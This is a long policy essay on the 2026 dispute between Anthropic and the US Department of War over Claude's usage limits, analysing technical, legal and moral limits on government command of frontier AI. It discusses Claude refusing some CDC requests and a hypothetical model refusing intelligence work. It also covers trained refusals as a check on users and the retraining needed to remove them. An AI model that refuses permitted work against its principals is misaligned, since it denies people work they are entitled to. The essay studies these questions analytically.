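# Can a government's claim to command frontier AI be limited? Technical, legal and moral constraints

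## The 2026 dispute over military use of Claude

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that ruled out certain uses. In autumn 2025 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since that September) told Anthropic to drop those terms and let the department use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts.

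*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts that neither side disputes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order on 27 August. Its account of a few episodes relies on statements by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who negotiated with Anthropic.

### Models, weights and usage policies

Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a handful of companies build such models. Claude is also a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce answers. With access to other software, it can carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

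Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. Developers who sell access to their models therefore guard the weights closely. Ordinary customers never receive them and instead send requests to a model running on servers that the developer or a cloud company operates.

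Anthropic restricts the use of commercial Claude in three ways. First, it trains the model to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in the second lawsuit by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. This gives the model a tendency to decline certain requests, called trained refusal. Second, separate programs called classifiers score the model's inputs and outputs while it runs and can sometimes block them. Third, customers accept a usage policy, a set of contract terms that bars them from using the model for listed purposes. The policy is legally binding, but nothing in the software stops a customer from breaking it.

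Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users and delivers through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic can see and do much less with Claude Gov than with its commercial product. A monitoring program still scores the department's prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Once a model is deployed on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

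The usage policy for this work was also less restrictive. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it never allowed the two uses in dispute. Judge Lin called that prohibition "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the department did with the model.

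In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the CDC to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. Government lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly against Anthropic, although the CDC had not been using Claude Gov.

### From first use to the January memorandum

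For most of this period the department did not regard the usage restrictions as a security problem. While the restrictions were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for the most demanding category of cloud work below the classified level. In July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

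The disagreement began in the autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department said Anthropic must remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two restrictions, which came to be known as its red lines.

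In this dispute, lethal autonomous warfare means letting the model identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch the strike on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. His objection to surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A more reliable model would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, but not this second argument about surveillance. Anthropic also presented its position as a matter of values as well as engineering, saying that giving up these limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

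From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. According to Judge Lin, the tone stayed respectful, and Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. They disagreed about how much control Anthropic was asking for. Michael later declared that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

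On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The instruction appeared in his memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) dates the build-up of the dispute from this memorandum. The department had made its demand of Anthropic some months earlier, but after 9 January an exception for one company would have gone against a written instruction from the Secretary.

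The argument also became public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and he gave an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with a software vendor that supports the department. It is unclear from the record whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's competence. Amodei told the department before it acted against Anthropic that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The D.C. Circuit still counted the episode among the department's reasons for doubting that Claude would perform as needed.

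### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government does not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" it. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or open to tampering.

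Hegseth then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said the department might instead compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President direct private production for national defence.

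Replacing Claude was harder than the remark about other vendors implied. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an opinion piece updated the day after the meeting, described Claude as the only model then integrated into the military's classified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly signed an agreement for classified use just that week.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the department the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses are beyond what the technology can safely do.

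President Trump replied on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to dictate how the military fights, and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology at once. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that time, he said, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply".

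About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and that the company's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that, taken literally, this would bar Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, from supplying the computing on which Anthropic runs.

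Several civilian agencies began ending their use of Claude the same day. Within a day of the posts, OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, announced its own contract for classified military work.

The formal steps came after the public ones. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk that Anthropic posed. He argued that the risk had grown from a manageable business negotiation into an unacceptable threat because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

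On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations against Anthropic under two procurement statutes: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department's Chief Information Officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Contractors could still deal with Anthropic in their other business, which Hegseth's post had forbidden. Anthropic received notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

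### Indispensable and dangerous

The two threats of 24 February rested on opposite assumptions about Anthropic. Compelling production under the Defense Production Act implies that national defence needs the product, while a supply chain designation implies that the supplier is a danger the government must keep out. Judge Lin remarked on the mismatch, and Endrias and Rozenshtein had argued in early March that the government could not credibly hold both views within a single week.

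The positions are less contradictory than they look. A product can be essential while its supplier is unreliable, and the more an army depends on the product, the more an unwelcome restriction could hurt. Endrias and Rozenshtein grant that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation is a real concern. That concern helps explain why the department wanted the red lines removed, but it fits less well with what the department did next. Hegseth kept Claude in military networks for up to six more months, and according to a Wall Street Journal report that Endrias and Rozenshtein cite, American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. The delay alone proves little, because a large organisation needs time to move off software, but using the technology in combat is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

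A federal district court in California set aside the designation under section 3252 on 27 August 2026. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably reconsider the D.C. Circuit ruling at Anthropic's request.

Other governments want these models too, and most will have to get them from private companies. If a company will supply its model only on certain conditions, and a government demands it without them, does anything in the technology, the law or morality entitle or enable the company to refuse?

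## What it means to command a model and to limit that command

A government commands a model when it can use the model as it chooses, whether or not the developer agrees. A limit on that command is anything that prevents such use, strips the government's order of legal force, or makes the order wrong to give. Applying these definitions requires knowing what the government wants from the developer. In the Anthropic dispute, officials asked for new contract wording and also threatened to compel production. A company with a weak case against one demand can have a strong case against another.

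### Five demands

The least a government can ask is that the developer keep supplying the model on terms it has already accepted. The government may also want to be served before other customers, which the Defense Production Act has long allowed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that a priority order to an AI company would move the government to the front of the queue for the same product everyone else gets.

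A government can go further and ask a company to drop its contractual limits. The Department of War asked this of Anthropic, and agreeing would not have changed Claude Gov's weights. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to argue that its restrictions are part of the service, so a model without them is a product it has never sold. The argument is weak technically but may matter a good deal legally, because the reach of the Defense Production Act depends partly on whether the product already exists.

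Retraining changes a model's weights, but winning a contract dispute does not, so a government that wins one may find that the model still declines some of its requests. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, imagines such a case in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The department obtains Claude without usage terms, and Claude refuses to sort what look like English-language emails and phone intercepts because the work might be domestic surveillance. The department then asks for an equally intelligent model without the refusals. The company answers that it has no such product and that the department cannot specify one, because nobody fully understands how a model's trained values relate to its abilities.

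*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) makes the stronger claim that stripping out trained safeguards produces "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably where mistakes are most serious. This goes too far as a general rule. As the paper notes, Anthropic had already tuned Claude Gov to have fewer restrictions, and Anthropic's evidence was that government customers liked how the model performed. Developers can remove some refusals without ruining a model. But removing them takes work, so a government that asks this of a company that disagrees with the purpose is asking for the company's work as well as its consent.

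A government that had the weights could run and retrain the model without asking the developer again, but the model would still go out of date. A deployed copy of Claude does not degrade or improve, and Anthropic must train a new model to replace it. By jhallard's estimate, a model obtained today would no longer be at the frontier within a quarter and might trail what competitors use within a year. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might gradually increase its control over AI companies, similarly distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it.

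A government that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs the developer to keep improving the model, which is the hardest thing to compel. In jhallard's account, a small number of researchers hold the necessary knowledge, and many of them are rich enough to leave and free under Californian law to join a rival. Under compulsion they work shorter hours and write more defensive paperwork. A few important people resign, teams have to reorganise, investors become alarmed, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The account describes how this could happen but gives no evidence of how often it would. A government could also turn to a more willing company, as the Department of War did. Still, research depends on people wanting it to succeed much more than steelmaking does, because a factory that objects to an order can still deliver the same steel.

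| Demand | What the developer has to do | What it takes from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supplying on agreed terms | Carry on, perhaps serving the government first | Nothing new |
| Drop the contractual limits | Accept a clause such as "all lawful uses" | A signature |
| Remove trained refusals | Retrain the model | Labour |
| Hand over the weights | Give up a copy that the government can run and alter | Property |
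| Keep improving the model | Build new versions for as long as the government wants them | Continuing labour |

Success with one demand can make another unnecessary. A government with the weights and enough skilled engineers could remove the refusals itself.

### Buyer and sovereign

A state can act as a buyer, choosing what to purchase and on what terms, or as a sovereign, using powers that only a government has. American free speech law already relies on this difference. Courts give the government more room to respond to speech when it manages its contractors than when it regulates the public.

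Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government was using sovereign power against Anthropic rather than acting as a buyer. Ending a contract would have been a buyer's decision, but the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors went much further. She also pointed to the public denunciations. Making an example of one company works by deterring others, here presumably AI developers and defence contractors, and she regarded that as regulation.

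Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that the government may decline to buy. Lee and colleagues report that Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, did not dispute the government's right to refuse Anthropic's business or even to remove Claude from its supply chain, but objected to the attempt to destroy the company. The company may also decline to sell. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sided with the government, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* but writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He opposes a vendor supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses.

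A government that excludes a company also controls what other people buy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the 2018 supply chain statute lets agencies exclude a source from both prime contracts and subcontracts. A contractor that would have chosen Claude for government work then cannot use it. Compelling a company removes its option to walk away. A government can try to do both at once. In the post that announced the ban, Hegseth also declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months.

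In practice, a very large buyer can achieve much of what a sovereign can. The government conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Judge Lin observed that his department could enforce the order anyway by quietly denying further contracts to firms that disobeyed. Each denial would look like an ordinary purchasing decision. A useful question is therefore whether the government is choosing what it will use itself or steering what others do.

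### Restraining and conscripting

Safety regulation also gives the state a different kind of power over models, the power to restrain a developer by forbidding a release, setting conditions on it, or requiring information. For example, the Department of Commerce reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, 2026). President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Rozenshtein calls Hegseth's apparent threat to use the Act's power of compulsion "an enormous escalation".

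A company can usually satisfy a restraint by shelving the product. Conscription removes that choice because the state insists on having the product. Someone can therefore support strict licensing of dangerous models and still deny that a government may force a developer to build one. However, an agency with the power to delay a release could use that restraint to aid conscription, by offering to approve the release in return for favourable military terms.

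### Technical, legal and moral limits

A technical limit makes a command impossible or difficult to carry out. A legal limit makes it invalid, so that nobody has a duty to obey and a court can set it aside. A moral limit makes it wrong to give or obey, regardless of whether it is legal.

A lawful command can be impossible to carry out. Suppose Congress passed a valid law requiring Anthropic to correct a fault overnight in a copy of Claude Gov already running on a military network. Anthropic could not comply, because it could not reach that copy and would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

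Any contractor could have obeyed Hegseth's order by cancelling a subscription, but the order was void because the Secretary had no authority to give it.

A command can be lawful and technically possible but still wrong. Suppose no law stops an agency from buying commercial location records, and the agency has a model identify everyone who attended a peaceful protest and write a profile of each person. The model does this accurately, and no court objects. Many people would still think the order was wrong, and showing that the profiles were accurate or that no statute forbade the order would not answer their objection.

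So none of these limits implies another, but a government that can overcome one can use that power to bypass another. For example, if a developer's only protection is that the model refuses, a government can remove it with a valid order to retrain the model. A government that already holds the weights can break the law and argue about it afterwards if a statute is the only protection.

### When a limit binds

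The red lines were hard to enforce. Suppose the department had kept them in the contract and then used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans. Without seeing the prompts, Anthropic would probably have learned of the breach only through a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that contract language alone often fails to constrain behaviour under pressure.

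The government's lawyers made a similar complaint, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it, regardless of the contract. Judge Lin accepted that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. But the department tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares the results with earlier models and human answers, and it offered nothing in its record to explain why these tests would miss hidden tampering. Anthropic has no comparable way to examine what the department does.

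An observer who detects a breach must also be able to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework that lacks this power. Testing of new models by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the testing requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. This example concerns a state trying to restrain companies, but the same defect would weaken any body set up to watch the state.

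A trained refusal seems stronger, because the model refuses a forbidden request immediately, without an inspector. Its strength depends on who can retrain the model. As long as only the developer holds the weights and no law compels the developer to change them, the refusal can stop a government. Once the government can retrain the model or order someone to do so, the refusal delays the government and perhaps leaves it with a somewhat worse model. The delay may be useful, since it gives courts and legislators a chance to react. The size of both effects depends on how well such safeguards resist removal, which experiments can test.

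Statutes raise a different problem when the executive decides what they mean. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit called the meaning of "supply chain risk" under the 2018 statute a novel and difficult question, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. According to Steptoe, the court's September ruling required only that the Secretary's finding be reasonable, and it resolved ambiguity in the government's favour on national security grounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most AI suppliers would fit that description, although the court also relied on refusals by Claude and on Anthropic's conduct. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing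 Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

Even a court that defers this much limits the Secretary, because it can reject an unreasonable finding. If no court could review the finding, the statute would constrain him only as far as he chose. A safeguard can do little until an outsider acts on it. Section 3252, the other statute used against Anthropic, requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters with no such discussion, and Congress did not ask for more. The omission had consequences only after Anthropic sued and Judge Lin read the letters.

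These cases support the view that a limit binds a government only if someone other than the official giving the command can detect a breach and act on it. The developer could do this, but so could a judge, a legislative committee, an inspector or an engineer whose help the government needs.

Officials often obey rules that nobody enforces, out of conscience or professional habit or because a government lawyer told them to, so such rules are worth writing. But these rules don't bind a government, because an official who follows a rule only by choice can also stop, and the people whom the rule protects may never find out. Conversely, an invalid order can still have an effect. After Hegseth's post, several law firms advised clients that they might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat under the Defense Production Act could change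 a company's behaviour even if the government never won in court.

Moral limits pass the test only when people refuse to comply. Their refusal has more effect when the government needs their continuing labour than when it already has what it wants. By rejecting the department's terms in February, Anthropic could withhold future models, but it could not take back the copies of Claude that the department already had.

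## The argument that an elected government should set the terms

In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The post was full of insults, but others have made the same claim more calmly. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed what Thayer, one of its fellows, describes as the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a similar case on X, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson quoted him with approval in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*.

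Put as strongly as possible, their argument has four steps:

1. Decisions about war and national security belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A supplier that limits what the government may do with a general-purpose tool is in effect making some of those decisions.
3. The law already limits what the officials may do.
4. So no supplier may add limits of its own.

A frontier model is a general-purpose tool that can read intercepts, write software and plan supply routes. It may be used in almost any part of a military operation, so a contract clause about its use can affect many decisions at once. By contrast, a company that makes only torpedoes has little influence over how a war is fought when it declines to make anything else.

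The argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's red lines are wise. Luckey thought the question of who decides was more fundamental than any debate over particular terms. Someone can find mass surveillance abhorrent and still think Dario Amodei is the wrong person to forbid it. Thompson, who comes close to this view, feels "tremendous discomfort" about what AI can do for surveillance but wants legislators to deal with it.

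### Officials, executives and voters

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that elected officials should decide when and how the country fights. Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the department. The usual reason is that voters can remove a government whose wars they dislike. Amodei, by contrast, is "not elected and not accountable to the public", as Thompson points out.

But voters cannot judge what they never hear about. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), the public argument over Claude's part in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, began only after someone leaked the story to the press. Surveillance of voters is even harder for them to judge, since it usually works only while they don't know about it. Thompson gives an example that counts against his own side.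 He notes that the National Security Agency belongs to the Department of War, and that Edward Snowden's disclosures a decade ago showed it could be "aggressive and creative" in deciding what surveillance the law allowed. He adds that one might have hoped telephone companies would take a stand then, as Anthropic has now.

Defenders of the government can reply that secrecy does not make executives more accountable. Amodei answers to a board and to investors, and no citizen can vote him out. He also would not know about a secret use, because Anthropic cannot see what the department types into Claude Gov. Officials who run secret programmes at least have to deal with congressional committees, inspectors general and sometimes judges.

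This is a good reason not to put a company in charge of military policy, but a weaker reason to object when a company declines to take part. An executive who refuses to supply a tool takes away one means of military action but gains no power to direct what soldiers do. How much the refusal matters depends on what else the government can use.

### Conditions of sale

Emil Michael wrote in his memo of 2 March that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. On this view, the contract terms are themselves the veto, however the company uses them.

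A supplier that refuses a customer's terms does not have a veto, though, because the customer can go elsewhere. OpenAI had its own contract for classified work within a day of the ban. When Judge Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, likewise told the D.C. Circuit that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

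AFPI responds that the department had come to depend on Claude. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot sell into the defence system, market itself as indispensable, and then claim a right to decide when the country may use its product. This argument has some merit, because the department had no other model on its classified systems in February and needed months to replace Claude. A rival that could take over in August would not help an officer who needed a model in March.

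But the department became dependent on a product that already had these limits. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been the status quo for two years, and the company gave up most of them during the negotiations. Dependence would be a much stronger complaint against a company that waited until the army could not do without its product and then added a new prohibition. Dependence also supports a duty to keep supplying the product during a handover, but it does not show that the customer may demand a less restricted product than the one it chose to rely on.

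A refusal would also come much closer to a veto if every company able to build a frontier model insisted on the same two limits, which is not far-fetched when there are so few such companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but OpenAI itself took the contract.

### Products that are not fit for a purpose

Military suppliers often say what their products are not fit for, and nobody treats this as an attempt to command the military. An aircraft manual, for example, gives a maximum speed and load. Anthropic similarly described its usage policy as covering "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing"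 the department's expertise in running operations. He later said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

The comparison with an aircraft is imperfect because a pilot can exceed the stated speed in an emergency and take the risk, while Anthropic wanted a promise that the department would not use Claude in certain ways at all. If reliability were the only concern, a blunt warning and a clause making the department responsible for the results might have been enough. The comparison also hardly applies to surveillance, where much of Anthropic's worry was that Claude would do the job well.

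Luckey's more practical objection was that somebody has to decide what the limits mean. If a company allows autonomous systems only for defence, he asked, what counts as autonomous, and what counts as defensive? His examples were protecting an asset during an offensive action and parking a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards the group's presence as aggression. A commander cannot wait for a court to settle such questions, and a cautious one may avoid a use that the contract allows.

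The vagueness of words like "defensive" is probably the best support for the claim that contract terms amount to military decisions, but "lawful", the word in the department's preferred clause, is no clearer. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department's own lawyers will usually decide what "lawful" means. The government can fairly say that those lawyers work for elected officials. Still, both clauses leave someone to interpret vague words under pressure, so the vagueness of Anthropic's limits cannot by itself justify replacing them.

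### The evidence for an "operational veto"

In his memo, Michael also accused Anthropic of claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He first explained the charge on 24 March, three weeks after the designation, in a second sworn statement in the California case. He based it on the meeting of 4 December 2025 and on the real-time calls that he said Anthropic would have required for exceptions to its red lines.

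If Anthropic's leaders did ask for such calls, the worry is easy to understand, because no officer facing an incoming attack wants to telephone Anthropic for permission to respond. Judge Lin described the same conversation as an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions to its usage policy, and saw no sign that the company was seeking wider control. Both descriptions can be true, because somebody has to grant exceptions, while a flat ban requires no call. By offering exceptions, Anthropic may have proposed the arrangement that the department found hardest to accept. The account of the request for calls comes only from Michael, who was the department's negotiator and also wrote its risk assessment.

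Anthropic could not reach a deployed copy of Claude Gov, so an officer who skipped the call would have broken a contract, but the program would have kept running. Michael, however, had sworn on 17 March that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He dropped that claim in his statement a week later and addressed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

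The other evidence is the conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record names neither the operation nor the software vendor who heard the remark. A Semafor report quoted by Stratechery appears to describe the same episode. Soon after the Maduro raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior executive at Palantir, which supplies Claude to classified users, during one of their regular check-ins. The Palantir executive "gathered from the exchange" that Anthropic disapproved, and told the Pentagon. Semafor's source was a senior defence official, so the report is an official's account of an executive's impression of what someone at Anthropic had said. Anthropic denied that it had objected.

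If Semafor's timing is right, the conversation took place after the raid and could not have affected it. Michael's memo also weakens the charge, because he wrote in it that Anthropic's existing terms "clearly permitted" the use in question. If he was right, the company had no contractual ground for stopping it.

The D.C. Circuit gave the government's evidence more weight. Steptoe reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo if both refer to the same operation. The majority also thought it reasonable to fear refusals during active operations, and concluded that Anthropic could constrain the department simply by how it trained Claude, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

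Every developer shapes its model in training, though. Hegseth's fear could be reasonable even if Anthropic never sought a veto. On the evidence so far, the company wanted to rule out two kinds of use in advance and keep the power to grant exceptions. A commander might reasonably prefer a supplier that asks for neither. But nobody has shown that Anthropic stopped an operation or tried to.

### Starlink near Crimea

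The best-known case of a supplier affecting an operation in progress comes from Ukraine. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That September they sent explosive sea drones, guided over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

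Isaacson corrected this within days of publication. Coverage near Crimea was already off. The Ukrainians had thought it was on, and when they asked Musk to enable it for the attack, he refused. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

The corrected story supports the government's argument more strongly than anything in the Anthropic record, even though declining to extend a service is less serious than cutting off a customer during an attack. A businessman whom no voter had chosen for the job weighed the danger of escalation with Russia, and his judgement determined whether an attack could go ahead as planned. Musk seems to have partly accepted the government's argument, since he later said he would have turned the service on if the American president had ordered him to.

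In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious allegation, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage that was already working in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the autumn of 2022. Reuters cited people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, Musk did what Michael feared Amodei would do.

Musk could do this because SpaceX runs the network, so his decisions took effect at once. Anthropic had handed over a copy of its model, so it could only withhold the next version, which would not interrupt a battle. A developer that served the military from its own computers would be much closer to Musk's position. Whether a supplier has anything like a veto therefore depends more on who runs the system than on the wording of its usage policy.

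In September 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded from Crimea that if the armed forces were going to rely on commercial systems in war, they needed assurances that those systems would be available. A government can ask for such assurances before it depends on a supplier, and choose another if it does not get them.

### Whether existing law is enough

When Anthropic hesitated over the new clause, Michael emailed the company and asked it to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". The reasoning is that Congress has already decided what the military may do, and a company that wants stricter rules can campaign for them like anyone else. Thompson asks what standard should determine what is allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress.

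Amodei answered that those laws came before the technology. In his statement of 26 February, he wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Thompson largely grants the point. He writes that many of the safeguards people thought they had came mostly from the effort that surveillance used to take. An agency could lawfully look into almost anyone, but it had too few analysts to do this for the whole population.

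The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, also disputes the premise. It argues that mass surveillance of Americans would be illegal anyway, and that the department never explained why it objected to a clause forbidding it. It adds that federal courts have repeatedly found the administration's actions unlawful, so a promise to stay within the law offers limited reassurance.

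The department and Amodei disagree about what the law forbids, but either view weakens the government's argument. If the law already bans mass surveillance, Anthropic's clause doesn't stop the department from doing anything it is entitled to do. If the law allows mass surveillance, it does not limit the use in dispute. Luckey's point about definitions partly answers the first objection, because even a redundant clause can start arguments about its meaning. The government can also say that when Congress leaves something legal, it makes a democratic choice that a company should respect. That is sometimes true, but Congress can hardly have chosen to permit a kind of surveillance that was impractical when it wrote the law.

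Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, therefore argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. In passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, he suggests that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten compulsion.

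He takes the argument from accountability more seriously than Hegseth does. An appointed Secretary set the "any lawful use" rule in a memorandum, and no legislator voted on it. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks Congress has been absent from the whole affair, including the department's change of name, which only Congress can make legal. Thompson and the Center for American Progress also want legislation, though they agree on little else.

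Commentators disagree about how a company should behave until Congress acts. Thompson thinks it should defer to the government, while the Center for American Progress calls Anthropic's attempt to keep its limits admirable. Rozenshtein's proposal does not settle this, though he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### From accountability to compulsion

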